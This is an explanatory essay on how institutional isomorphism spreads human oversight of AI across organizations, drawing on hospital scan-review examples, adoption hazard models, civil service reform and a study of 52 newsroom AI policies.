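# Institutional isomorphism and the spread of human oversight of AI among organizations

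## What is institutional isomorphism, and what counts as human oversight?

Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organizations in the same field become alike partly because they need to be seen as legitimate, not only because the shared practices are more efficient. The idea comes from sociology, and its best-known statement dates from 1983. Managers at hospitals and banks now have to decide whether a person approves each AI output, monitors the system for problems or is not involved, and they decide with regulators, professional bodies and rivals in mind. The theory was developed to explain decisions made under such pressures, so it can be used to study why human oversight of AI spreads, and why it sometimes spreads in name only.

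### Why organizations grow alike

In the early twentieth century, the sociologist Max Weber attributed the spread of bureaucracy to the market economy and the modern state. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983, reprinted 2000) argued that the state and the professions had since replaced the market as the driving force. It also argued that once a field is established, sensible managers who try to change their organizations make them more alike, even if nobody intends this and it doesn't improve performance.

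DiMaggio and Powell had both seen this in their own research. As Harrison (2024) recounts in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, DiMaggio had studied New England performance venues that offered both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare in the mid-nineteenth century, and later adopted standard programmes that kept elite and popular culture apart. Powell had studied book publishing, where corporations bought up generalist family firms and the houses came to specialise in trade, scholarly or popular books. These cases, like most of the classic evidence for the theory, are only analogies for AI.

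An organizational field is the set of organizations that recognise one another as part of one area of life. *Institutional Isomorphism*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations, quotes the original definition of a field as organizations that "in the aggregate, constitute a recognized area of institutional life". A hospital's field includes other hospitals, the firms that sell it scanners and software, the insurers that pay it, the ministry that inspects it and the society that certifies its radiologists. A field is therefore wider than a market, and much of the pressure to conform comes from bodies that do not compete with the hospital.

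Legitimacy is the general belief that an organization acts as such an organization should. A hospital that let its accountants prescribe drugs would lose legitimacy even if the prescriptions were good. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) had already argued that much formal structure is "myth and ceremony". Managers set up an office or procedure because society regards it as the proper means to an end. This brings the organization support and improves its odds of survival, whether or not the procedure works. To protect daily work from the ceremony, managers let the two differ, which is known as decoupling. A myth in this sense can be true, but it only requires everyone to assume that everyone else accepts it.

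Competition can also make organizations alike, so the theory has to separate its effects from those of institutional pressure. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a lecture at the University of Bergen, Powell (2023) argued that where competition is fierce and poor performers fail, organizations in the same niche come to resemble one another and no further explanation is needed. Where competition is weaker, they may still converge if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of three conditions holds: they answer to the same formal or informal regulation (coercive pressure), success is ambiguous or hard to predict (mimetic pressure, the pull to copy), or a profession is actively extending its standards through training and certification (normative pressure).

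### One hospital, three pressures

Suppose a hospital has bought an AI tool for reading head scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives the probability that the patient is bleeding inside the skull. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tool as a worked example. The hospital's managers must decide whether a radiologist has to sign off on each reading before anyone acts on it.

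If only competition mattered, hospitals would end up with whatever worked. If sign-off caught enough missed bleeds to justify its cost, hospitals without it would lose patients and contracts until they adopted it or closed, and if it only added delay, the hospitals that insisted on it would suffer instead. But a patient with a head injury goes to the nearest emergency department and can't compare how hospitals read scans, so competition gives managers little evidence, at best, of whether sign-off works.

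Coercive pressure comes from organizations the hospital depends on. The health ministry may require a named doctor on every diagnosis, or the liability insurer may refuse to cover readings that no doctor has signed. The managers would then adopt sign-off to keep the hospital's licence or insurance, even if they privately thought it useless.

Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when nobody knows the right answer. Without good figures on whether the errors caught by sign-off outweigh the delays it causes, hospital managers copy a teaching hospital they admire. If that hospital has a radiologist review every scan, the practice spreads, but letting the tool clear normal scans alone would spread just as easily.

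Normative pressure comes through the staff. The radiologists trained in similar programmes, hold the same credentials and move between hospitals, and most of them may take for granted that a doctor reads the image. A new head of department brings the rule from their last job. Meyer and Rowan used the doctor as an example of an institution, a role that society has made the proper means of managing illness. They noted that people expect certain work to go to the proper occupation, and that the law often requires this, whether or not it is efficient.

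Any of these pressures could produce the same line in the hospital's procedures, which makes the theory hard to test. A textbook chapter on institutional theory, *How Are Organizations Shaped by Broader Social-Political-Cultural Processes?*, matches coercion to rules that people follow from expediency, normative pressure to obligations they feel, and imitation to beliefs they take for granted. Rules are the easiest of these to see and change, and the least deeply rooted. The difference between the pressures therefore shows up later. A hospital that requires sign-off only because its insurer does can be expected to drop the requirement when the insurer does, while a hospital whose radiologists regard an unsigned scan as malpractice will probably keep it.

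Real cases combine these pressures. Harrison describes an example that DiMaggio and Powell themselves recall, the New York public television station WNET during the Reagan administration's budget cuts. The station depended on government money and had critics in Washington to placate. It was also exposed to two other pressures, since organizations tend to copy one another when they are uncertain and become more alike as staff move between them. Consultants recommended replacing its many small autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, partly to make it seem modern, and the station ended up looking much like any other broadcaster.

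Managers also don't always give in. The same textbook chapter reports five responses listed by the organization theorist Christine Oliver: acquiescence, compromise, avoidance, defiance and manipulation. Instead of acquiescing, our hospital's managers could demand sign-off only for high-risk scores, keep the inspectors away from the night shift, refuse outright, or lobby the radiologists' society to rewrite its standard. Isomorphism also differs from diffusion, the sociologists' term for the spread of a practice. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* explains that researchers have often treated likeness as the cause of diffusion, when it is a possible result.

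In the Bergen lecture, Powell conceded that coercive isomorphism sounds much like the older idea of resource dependence, in which organizations bend to whoever controls what they need. He added that the 1983 article explained how practices spread but not how they die out, and that it left open what happens when the pressures conflict. These gaps are serious for human oversight of AI, because a regulator may demand a reviewer in the same year that the most admired firm in the field removes one.

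### The forms of human oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement that lets a person check, stop, change or overrule what an AI system does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) define it similarly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, as the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. Gaube and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a deliberate activity that is assigned to particular people to reduce risk, and that is effective when it makes harm rarer or less severe. Their definition is better for designing a safeguard, but the broader one suits a study of how oversight spreads, because every hospital in a country can adopt an arrangement that doesn't prevent any injuries.

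When most people think of human oversight, they picture a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it is taken. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare this person to a gate. For example, a scan report waits in a queue, and no one acts on it until the radiologist signs it.

With a human on the loop, a person monitors a running system and can step in. Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch, because the system produces its result by default and the person can only prevent or alter it. They place the dividing line on an older scale of automation, between the level at which the computer acts if the human approves and the next level up, at which the human has a limited time to veto. In the hospital, the first rule holds a report until someone signs it, while the second sends it to the emergency team after two minutes unless somebody objects. If the radiologist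 is busy elsewhere, the report is held under the first rule and sent under the second.

Review after the fact comes too late to change the cases reviewed. For example, a senior radiologist might go through last month's readings, find that the tool misses small bleeds in elderly patients, and have the threshold changed. Baum and Laux classify review by whether it happens before a result takes effect, not by how long it is delayed. If the hospital held all its reports until a daily review, that would still be control before the event.

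The broadest form of human oversight is command over use, in which people decide whether a system runs at all, for which patients and within what limits, and can withdraw it. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) takes the term "human-in-command" from European Union guidelines of 2019 and explains it as people keeping the final say even when the AI performs autonomously. Sometimes no other form is feasible. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene, though a person can still set how sensitive the brakes are. They sensibly add that someone must be able to revisit the setting, since a choice nobody can revise is design rather than oversight.

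Each form of oversight has a drawback. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), approval gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises. Monitoring preserves speed but depends on vigilance, which fades. Setting objectives and watching aggregate results scales well but reveals harm to individuals late. The same work calls approval of every action "impossible by construction" for AI agents, systems that plan and act over long tasks, which is a slight overstatement because many agents do stop to ask. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users tend to approve one prompt after another until they no longer pay close attention to what they are approving.

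Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight in the strict sense belongs with the switch, because an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it, while an approver is part of it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) agrees that a gate people pass as a matter of routine supplies no oversight. The warning is fair, but a definition without approval would exclude what most organizations currently mean by oversight. The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to monitoring as confidence grows. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human". This report therefore counts approval as oversight and treats whether a given approval does any good as a separate question.

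All these forms rest on the human-authority norm, the shared expectation that an accountable person, not a machine, has the final say over important decisions. No single arrangement guarantees that an organization meets this norm. A board that keeps real command over a largely automatic triage system may meet it. A hospital can breach it even with a signature on every scan, if the person signing has no practical way to disagree. Gaube and colleagues call this the illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

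### A policy, a reviewer and a result

Ask hospitals in a survey whether they have human oversight of AI, and four of them could truthfully answer yes from very different positions.

- The first has a written policy that a doctor reviews AI readings, and nobody in particular does it.
- The second has put a radiologist's name on the rota.
- The third has also given that radiologist enough minutes per scan, access to the images and the patient's history, and the authority to overrule the tool without having to justify it to a manager.
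- At the fourth, patients fare better than they would have if the tool had run alone.

A hospital can stop at any of these points. Mitchell and colleagues observe that governance frameworks place heavy demands on overseers but barely address whether anyone can realistically meet them at each decision. Xie and Cullen (2025) similarly complain in *Beyond Procedural Compliance* that the main guidelines and laws require effective oversight without defining the capacity it requires.

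The difference between a reviewer who exercises oversight and one who is merely listed on a rota is fairly well understood. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) repeats four requirements from earlier research: the overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions. The hospital can supply the power with an override button and the knowledge with a good display, but self-control and intentions depend on daily working conditions. A tired radiologist with a hundred scans still to clear may have full formal power to override the AI but not use it.

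Results are harder still to assess, because a capable reviewer can leave outcomes unchanged or make them worse. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers miss errors and sometimes introduce new errors and biases. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm: taking over when the system fails, catching its mistakes while it runs, and relying on it appropriately enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone. Showing that a hospital can do the first does not show that it can do the other two. Oversight can also exist without any policy, as when radiologists check every reading out of professional habit, and surveys of written policy will miss it.

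### Three routes through a field

Organizations could adopt human oversight as a ritual. For example, regulators and insurers might ask for a reviewer, and every hospital might appoint one who signs the AI's readings without changing them. Coercion is the most likely cause, because an inspector can check a signature far more easily than whether the reviewer thought about the reading, but copying a rival's policy document would have the same effect.

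Human oversight could spread as a professional standard. Radiologists would learn in training how to challenge an AI tool's findings, examiners would test that skill, and doctors who signed off on scans without reading them would lose standing among colleagues. Staff would take the practice with them when they changed jobs, and it could survive the repeal of the law that first required it.

Oversight could also lose ground if managers imitate leading organizations that automate. If an admired hospital lets the tool clear normal scans and its waiting times fall, managers elsewhere will see the shorter waits long before anyone counts the missed bleeds. They will not all follow at once, because organizations have different adoption thresholds. An organization's adoption threshold is the share of its peers that must make a change before it does too, and it depends on circumstances. A cautious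 board may hold out until most of the region has switched, while a hospital that cannot fill its night shift may need only one example.

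## How can one tell which pressure is spreading a practice?

Law, copying and professional standards can each spread human oversight through a field, and the results can look the same. Suppose a researcher counts the hospitals that require a radiologist to sign off on AI readings. A few adopt the rule in the first two years, many more over the next four, and the remaining adopters follow slowly, so the total over time forms an S-curve. Imitation could produce this curve, because there are few adopters to copy early on and many later, but law or professional standards could produce it too.

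At least four histories can produce the same S-shaped adoption curve. The health ministry may have passed a law that large hospitals obeyed before small ones. The dominant supplier of scanning software may have added a sign-off screen to a new version, so that hospitals picked up the practice when they renewed their licences. Managers may have copied a hospital they admired. Or sign-off may catch enough missed bleeds to justify the delay, and each hospital may have discovered this for itself, starting with the busiest. Comparing the written policies doesn't show which of these happened either, because hospitals that obey the same law or buy from the same supplier can end up with matching paragraphs without having looked at each other's policies.

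Even the claim that organizations have become alike depends on what a researcher measures. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* reports that Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge (2009) found a high degree of isomorphism among British public organizations when they measured compliance with the pressures on them, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. Most researchers assume that the field is converging, without measuring it, and go straight to asking why.

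### Civil service reform in American cities

The classic test concerns how American cities hired staff. In the nineteenth century, elected officials gave city jobs to their supporters and could take them away. Civil service reform replaced this patronage with hiring by examination and protection against political dismissal. Congress introduced it for parts of the federal government in the Pendleton Act of 1883, and cities followed slowly. *Civil Service Adoption in America* (Anzia and Trounstine, 2024) reports that only 38% of 1,371 cities had it by 1940.

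The sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, compared cities in states that required civil service with cities elsewhere. The reform spread quickly in New York, Massachusetts and Ohio, which required it, and gradually in other states. Among the other cities, a city's own characteristics predicted whether it would adopt civil service before about 1915. Larger cities went first, as did cities with a bigger middle class, measured by low shares of manufacturing workers and of people who could not read. In later years these characteristics predicted adoption less and less. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities had adopted civil service to solve particular problems, while the later ones adopted it because people had come to expect it of a proper city.

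The first half of this result is solid, because the state mandates give a clear comparison. The second half is an inference from the fact that size and class stop predicting adoption. Legitimacy is one explanation, but there are more ordinary ones. The cities with the strongest need may adopt early, leaving cities that differ less from one another, so their characteristics predict less. Or the later adopters may have had a reason that nobody measured. Later researchers have also questioned whether early and late adopters have different motives. Kennedy and Fiss (2009), also described in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, found that early and late adopters alike expected gains in both efficiency and legitimacy.

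*Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* re-examined reform in 252 cities between 1900 and 1940 using duration analysis, a method that explains how long each case takes to change. It attributed the timing and location of reform largely to politics and local conditions. The factors that mattered were the state's own merit system, the city's legal freedom to govern itself, its size, its region, its share of foreign-born residents, the length of officials' terms and whether council members were elected citywide. These findings leave less room for the explanation that cities adopted reform because it had come to be widely seen as legitimate, though the effect of region could partly reflect neighbouring cities copying one another.

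Anzia and Trounstine then found that city employees were a cause almost everyone had left out. Firefighters and other city workers gained job security from civil service, and they campaigned for it where they had organized. In Salem, Oregon, firefighters dropped leaflets over the whole city in 1932 to promote a civil service ordinance. Among cities that had adopted civil service by 1940, 51% had a local branch of the firefighters' union, compared with 19% of those that had not.

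Some of that gap reflects other differences between the cities. After adjusting for population, region, state civil service law and the make-up of the residents, Anzia and Trounstine found that cities with a union branch were about 25 percentage points more likely to have civil service. When they compared only cities within the same state, the figure fell to 14 points, which suggests that state politics had encouraged both unions and reform. They acknowledge that these results don't prove that unions led cities to adopt civil service, since civil service may also have made it easier for workers to organize.

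A human oversight rule that requires a radiologist to sign every scan protects both patients and radiologists' work. If radiologists lobby for the rule and a researcher leaves them out of the analysis, the researcher could easily attribute its spread to imitation or to a general belief that sign-off is proper.

### Early tailoring and late copying in hospitals

In *Customization Or Conformity?*, Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997) used a better way to detect conformity, studying what organizations adopted as well as when. They combined survey and archival data on more than 2,700 US hospitals to study total quality management (TQM), a set of methods for reducing errors and improving performance that many American firms and hospitals adopted. Early adopters customized TQM to make their own hospitals more efficient, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the form that had become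 normal.

The researchers also knew which hospitals had alliances with one another and which belonged to the same hospital system. AcaWiki's *Customization or conformity?*, a summary of the paper, says they expected late adopters to have more standard programmes if more of their allies had TQM. They expected the opposite for early adopters, which could learn from their allies' experience and adapt the methods to their own wards. The same kind of tie would therefore encourage conformity among late adopters and help early adopters customize. The summary reports that the results strongly supported the framework.

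A single shock shared by every hospital, such as the same report or government programme, doesn't easily explain why having allies with TQM would push early hospitals away from the standard form and late ones towards it. The study's design doesn't rule out coercion, though. An accrediting body that began to ask for the standard programme in later years would also make late adopters uniform, and it might act through the same hospital systems.

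To tell which pressure is spreading human oversight of AI, researchers need the texts of the rules and the working arrangements, along with the dates. A hospital that wrote its own rule after finding that its tool misses small bleeds in elderly patients probably had its own reason for the rule. If another hospital has few or no elderly patients but adopts the same rule word for word, including the age limit, it copied the text from somewhere.

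### A model of who adopts next

Researchers usually study the timing of adoption with a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that an organization that has not yet adopted a practice will adopt it in the coming year. (Strictly it is a rate rather than a chance, but at low values the two are nearly the same.) For sign-off in hospitals, the model could be:

h(t) = h0 × exp(b1·rule + b2·share of peers + b3·professionals + b4·need)

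Here h(t) is the hazard in year t, and h0 is the baseline hazard for a hospital with none of the listed influences. "Rule" is 1 if a law or insurer requires sign-off and 0 otherwise. "Share of peers" is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of comparable hospitals that already have sign-off. "Professionals" might be the share of managers who are qualified doctors, and "need" might be the number of scans per radiologist. Each b, which the researcher estimates from the data, measures how strongly its influence speeds or slows adoption. Because exp turns sums into products, each influence multiplies the hazard, and an influence with a b of zero leaves it unchanged.

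In an invented example, the baseline hazard is 5% a year, and b1 and b2 are both 1.39. A rule alone multiplies the hazard by exp(1.39), or about 4, which raises it to 20%. If a hospital has no rule but half of its peers already use sign-off, the multiplier is exp(1.39 × 0.5), or about 2, and the hazard is 10%. A hospital with both the rule and half of its peers using sign-off has a hazard of 5% × 4 × 2, or 40%.

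Over several years these differences add up. If the hazards stayed fixed for five years, about 23% of the hospitals at the baseline would have adopted sign-off, against 41% of those with half their peers on board and 67% of those under the rule. In reality the peer share would not stay fixed. Every adoption raises it, which raises the hazard for everyone else, so copying can feed itself in a way that a rule doesn't. (An adoption threshold is a more abrupt version of the same idea.)

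In these terms, Tolbert and Zucker found that among cities that no state law compelled, b4 was large in the early years and shrank towards zero later. A researcher would also want to see b2 grow over the same years before treating this shift as evidence of imitation.

The model explains only the event that the researcher counts as adoption. A city adopted civil service reform on a particular date, but a hospital may write a policy on human oversight one year, name a reviewer the next and never give the reviewer enough time. The model is therefore worth fitting separately to each of these steps. If a rule quadrupled the hazard of writing a policy but left the hazard of giving reviewers more minutes per scan unchanged, that would be fairly direct evidence that the rule was producing written policies without improving oversight in practice.

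### Why the peer coefficient can mislead

Of the four coefficients, b2 is the easiest to misread. It is supposed to measure copying, but it will also pick up anything else that makes many organizations adopt the practice at around the same time.

Suppose no hospital copies another, so the true b2 is zero. For three years, each hospital without sign-off has a 5% chance of adopting it each year. At the start of the fourth year, newspapers report that a patient died after an AI tool missed a bleed, and the yearly chance rises to 10% at every hospital and stays there. The share of hospitals with sign-off at the start of each year goes from zero to about 10% over the first three years, and from 14% to 37% over the next four. The hazard is therefore low when few peers have adopted and high when many have. A researcher who fitted the model to these seven years and ignored the newspaper story would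 get a b2 of about 2 instead of zero, a stronger effect than in the worked example.

The standard remedy is to add year effects, which give every year its own baseline. The model then compares organizations only with others in the same year, which removes the influence of a scandal, recession or new product that reaches all of them. Anzia and Trounstine followed cities from 1900 to 1940, adjusting for population and each city's fixed characteristics, and found that cities were about 29 percentage points more likely to have civil service when they had a firefighters' union. Adding year effects reduced the figure to about 20 points, so roughly a third of the apparent effect had come from national trends that moved unions and reform together. They studied unions rather than peers, but a peer share is at least as exposed to the problem, because it tends to rise every year as a result of how it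 is defined.

If every hospital has the same peers, the peer share in any given year is identical for all of them, and year effects absorb it entirely, including any real copying. The researcher therefore needs hospitals whose peers differ, such as members of separate alliances. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes a case with local peers, in which Greve (1996) found that radio stations copied competitive strategies within their own geographic markets, leaving clusters of similar stations rather than one uniform industry. A national share would not have shown this pattern. Local peers bring back a smaller version of the original problem, though, because a regional inspector or a local lawsuit affects neighbours together, and hospitals tend to choose allies that resemble them.

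Hospitals can also copy a rival's sign-off rule only if they know about it. Imitation is plausible if they adopt their own rule only after the rival announces its rule, but if they adopt one before then, something else is driving both decisions. Some copying is learning rather than conformity. A manager who adopts sign-off because three neighbouring hospitals caught more bleeds with it has acted on evidence. One way to distinguish the two is to test whether the hazard of adoption depends on the neighbours' results or only on how many of them have adopted sign-off.

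Writers on AI already run into these problems. *Institutional Theory (IT) and Diffusion of Innovation (DOI)*, a theoretical essay on AI adoption, cites finance adopting AI-driven analytics 2.5 times faster than healthcare as an example of mimetic pressure. Banks may well copy each other more than hospitals do, but the gap could also come from their different rules, tidier data or different uses for the software. The figure also covers only the adoption of AI, not whether either sector keeps people in charge of it.

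### Criticisms of the theory and its tests

Mizruchi and Fein (1999), in *The Social Construction of Organizational Knowledge*, argued that researchers favoured the mimetic account. Of the 26 articles they reviewed that tried to measure and test the three pressures, only two measured all three. Imitation had received most of the attention, partly, they thought, because explanations based on power had gone out of fashion among North American social scientists. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* adds that imitation is easier to study with the statistical methods many of these researchers like to use. They can calculate the share of an organization's peers that have already adopted a practice from adoption dates alone, whereas measuring coercion requires finding out who threatened whom.

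This criticism is hard to dismiss. A study that measures only copying will attribute to copying the effects of any pressures it leaves out, as the newspaper story did in the example above. But some researchers have observed imitation more directly. Still and Strang (2009) followed an elite bank's benchmarking, in which it studied other firms' practices in order to borrow them. The bank chose to imitate prestigious firms and firms from which it had recruited executives. This is evidence of real copying, but it also shows why the pressures are so hard to separate, because executives who change employers are one of the main channels of normative pressure. Whether the bank was imitating other firms or hiring people who brought their habits with them is partly a matter of definition.

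Christine Oliver objected to the picture of organizations as passive. Her *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991), which set out the five responses from acquiescence to manipulation, argued that organizations can sometimes choose among them. They resist more readily when, for example, they depend little on whoever is pressing them or when different groups make incompatible demands. This complicates a hazard model, because a hospital that openly refuses to adopt sign-off counts as a non-adopter, just like one that never felt any pressure. The model may also count a hospital as a full adopter when it has compromised by signing off only high-risk scans.

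Manipulation is the most serious problem, because the organizations a rule governs help shape the rule. Edelman (1992) found that employment equity laws in the United States changed the structure of organizations and later their practice, but that the organizations had considerable influence over what compliance meant. If leading hospitals lobby for a sign-off rule that they already follow, a large b1 overstates the law's effect on them.

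The best reply to Oliver is that resistance is predictable, so a researcher can include it in the model. If hospitals give way to those they depend on, an insurer's rule should have a larger effect where that insurer pays more of the bills. Professions resist in predictable ways too. Jonsson (2009) found that mutual fund firms where financial analysts formed a strong collective were much slower to adopt index funds and socially responsible funds, which ran against the analysts' norms. So the sign of b3 can be a test. If radiologists' standards sustain sign-off, hospitals with many organized radiologists should be quicker to adopt it and slower to drop it.

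On average, knowing the pressures on an organization is only a modest help in predicting its behaviour. A meta-analysis by Lander and Heugens (2009), *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, found that isomorphic pressures do shape organizations, but that social structure has only a weak influence on what organizations do. The strength of that influence also varies with the characteristics of the field, and some fields do not converge at all. Kraatz and Zajac (1996) found that American colleges' programmes grew less alike as the field matured, because competition for students rewarded being different.

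The true influence is even weaker than the pooled average if the original studies mistook shared shocks for imitation, but it could be stronger if they measured the pressures crudely, as the difficulty of measuring coercion suggests. The variation between fields seems more useful than the average. Radiology, for example, has compulsory credentials and heavy regulation, so the pressures are probably stronger there than among software start-ups.

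Lander and Heugens also found that organizations that adopt the standard template improve their substantive performance as well as their image. This is hard to reconcile with the view that conformity is mostly ceremonial, and with Westphal and colleagues' expectation that more standard programmes would be less efficient. Legitimacy may attract money and staff that improve the work, or well-run organizations may conform more readily and would have done well anyway. Neither explanation would justify assuming that hospitals with standard oversight policies protect patients better.

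### What to look for in human oversight

The pressures are easiest to tell apart after a rule disappears or an admired organization abandons the practice. American cities provide little evidence of this kind because they rarely abolished civil service once they had it. AI oversight may provide more, since regulators are still revising their rules and leading firms change their tools every few months.

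The predictions below come from the theory and from older cases in city government and hospital management. They are not findings about AI. The last row describes a practice that spreads only because it works, which is the explanation to rule out before attributing the spread to any pressure.

| What spreads human oversight | Who adopts first | How uniform the texts are | What happens when the rule or the leader changes |
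|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive pressure | Organizations that depend most on the regulator, insurer or customer, close to the deadline | Very uniform under one rule, different across borders | Oversight shrinks after repeal; a leader's reversal matters little while the rule stands |
| Mimetic pressure | Uncertain organizations with close ties to an admired adopter | Close to the leader's text, including details that don't fit | Followers drop review soon after the leader does, even if no rule has changed |
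| Normative pressure | Organizations with many well-organized professionals, with or without a rule | Shared principles and vocabulary, with local procedures | Oversight outlasts repeal, and staff resist a leader's reversal until their profession changes its standard |
| Usefulness alone | Organizations with the most costly errors to catch | Varied, because each fits its own risks | Little changes until the AI improves or review becomes too expensive |

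## Are organizations' human-oversight policies becoming alike?

News organizations' AI policies have much in common. Most of those written in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 require a person to supervise what AI produces, though they differ on when and how much supervision is needed. Large US companies seem to be moving toward human oversight too. During 2025, a growing share of their executives said people would check the work of AI agents, although that share may have fallen in 2026.

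The evidence for convergence is weaker than it looks. To show that policies are becoming alike, researchers would need to compare the same organizations on at least two dates. The fullest study of policy texts covers only one date, and the best-known repeated survey covers plans and doesn't publish the same answer options every quarter.

### What 52 newsroom policies share

Becker, Simon and Crum (2023), in *Policies in Parallel?*, looked for AI policies at leading news organizations in Brazil, India and ten countries in Europe and North America. For each country they listed up to six of the most-used organizations of each type, such as newspapers, news agencies and public broadcasters, and added others that local experts recommended. They emailed all 207 organizations and ended up with 52 policies, most of them already online. Another ten organizations had a policy but wouldn't share it,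 seven were still writing one, eleven had none and 127 never replied.

Of the 207 organizations, 62 certainly had a policy. If none of the 127 that didn't respond had one, the true share was 30%, and if all of them did, it was 91%. The study therefore can't show that having a policy was normal in 2023, only how alike the available policies were. Some of the organizations that withheld their policies worried about looking amateurish beside their peers, which is the concern with legitimacy that the theory describes. Without the withheld policies, the sample probably lacks some of the roughest and oddest ones, which would make policies look more alike than they were.

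Two coders then independently read every policy and answered the same 35 questions about each, such as whether it requires human supervision. They disagreed on only 68 of 1,820 answers, so the counts below reliably describe the texts.

| Feature of the policy | Share of the 52 policies |
|---|---|
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 90% |
| Lists permitted uses of AI | 87% |
| Requires human supervision in some form | 85% |
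| Lists prohibited uses of AI | 67% |
| Requires human supervision of AI content at all times | 65% |
| Covers the protection of confidential sources | 54% |
| Provides for people to supervise the algorithm itself | 27% |
| Specifies how to disclose AI use | 15% |
| Mentions dependence on technology companies | 10% |
| Mentions any means of enforcement | 8% |

The newsrooms' policies agree most on general principles and much less on practical questions. Nearly every newsroom promises to tell readers when it has used AI, but only eight of the 52 say how, such as in a byline or a note at the end. Most want a person to check the article, but few want anyone to check the AI system that wrote it. Only four of the 52 mention any way of enforcing the rules, so the policies are similar mainly in what they promise.

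Becker and colleagues treated a feature as homogeneous if more than 60% of the policies shared it, and almost two thirds of their features passed. This threshold is low because shared absence also counts, so a yes-or-no feature fails only if between 40% and 60% of the policies have it. If the shares were spread evenly from zero to 100%, four in five such features would pass. Even the near-total absence of enforcement counts as homogeneity on this test. The 85% and 90% figures for supervision and disclosure are much better evidence of similarity than the overall pass rate.

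### Similar themes in different words

The researchers also compared the wording. They translated the policies into English where necessary, removed common words such as "the" and "which", and broke each text into sequences of five words. For every pair of policies they then calculated the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A and B are the counts of each sequence in the two texts. A · B multiplies the matching counts and adds the products, and |A| is the square root of the sum of A's squared counts. The distance ranges from 0, for texts with identical counts, to 1, for texts with no sequences in common. Suppose one policy has 100 different sequences and another has 400, with 50 appearing in both and none repeated within a policy. The distance is then 1 − 50 / (10 × 20), or 0.75.

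As a benchmark, the researchers ran the same comparison on ten general editorial guidelines, which are older documents covering topics such as accuracy and the treatment of sources. The most common distance was between 0.4 and 0.6 for two editorial guidelines and above 0.6 for two AI policies, so the AI policies were less alike in wording. If newsrooms in a hurry had simply copied a leader's text, one would expect the AI policies to be more alike than the editorial guidelines.

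Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to age, since editorial guidelines have had much longer to converge. That is plausible, but the benchmark is weak. Seven of its ten guidelines were originally in German, and the texts tended to cluster by original language even after translation, so the benchmark would look fairly uniform whatever its age. The AI policies also range from 87 words to 3,972, and differences in length increase the distance. In the example above, the distance would be 0.5 even if the longer policy contained every sequence in the shorter one. The comparison is evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't show how much newsrooms borrowed from one another.

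Newsrooms may have borrowed from the policies of the BBC and the German broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk. Both policies were early and widely discussed at industry conferences, and they are at the centre of the main cluster of similar texts. But a policy can also be at the centre because it is typical, even if no one copied it.

### Why the newsrooms agree

Becker and colleagues conclude that the policies converged on themes, within limits set by country and type of organization. They acknowledge that they can't establish the cause, but they favour imitation under uncertainty, and also point to journalism's strong professional identity and the small international community working on AI in news. They consider whether newsrooms simply started from similar concerns and knowledge, but find this less elegant and, citing Occam's razor, favour the explanation that newsrooms modelled parts of their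 policies on each other.

Occam's razor does not clearly favour copying. Newspapers already had editors who read articles before publication, so an editor could decide without copying anyone that someone should also read what a chatbot writes. ChatGPT also reached all the newspapers at once, and 29 of the 33 policies with a known date appeared in the first seven months of 2023. The hospitals that adopted sign-off after a newspaper story present the same difficulty, because their responses to a shared shock looked like imitation.

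Shared ownership may also explain some of the similarity. Becker and colleagues cite earlier work by Cools and Diakopoulos, who noticed that two outlets with the same owner had similar policies. The 52 organizations include at least one outlet and its owner, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and DPG Media. An owner that sets the rules for its outlets is exerting coercive pressure.

The 52 policies share principles but word them locally, which fits the spread of a professional standard somewhat better than the copying of a leading organization. The difference is only slight, given the problems with the text comparison, and going much further would require interviews with the people who drafted the policies.

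Differences by country and type of organization are harder to judge because the groups are so small. Among privately funded organizations, 77% listed both permitted and prohibited uses, against 31% of the 13 publicly funded ones. The publicly funded ones more often required constant supervision of the algorithm itself (31% against 13%). Nearly equal shares of the private and public groups required both disclosure and human supervision (79% and 77%). Country seems to matter more. All 14 organizations from Britain, Canada, the Netherlands and Switzerland required both, while three of the seven American ones did and two required neither.

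The peer-reviewed version, *Policies in parallel?* (2025), published in *Digital Journalism*, keeps these conclusions. *Guiding the Way* (De-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds, 2024), a study of 37 media guidelines from 17 countries, also found human oversight and the disclosure of automated content among the shared principles. Most of those guidelines came from Europe and North America, and the researchers worried that newsrooms elsewhere would adopt Western rules as their template. The two collections of guidelines probably overlap, so the second study confirms the first less independently than it seems to.

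### Newsrooms in 2026

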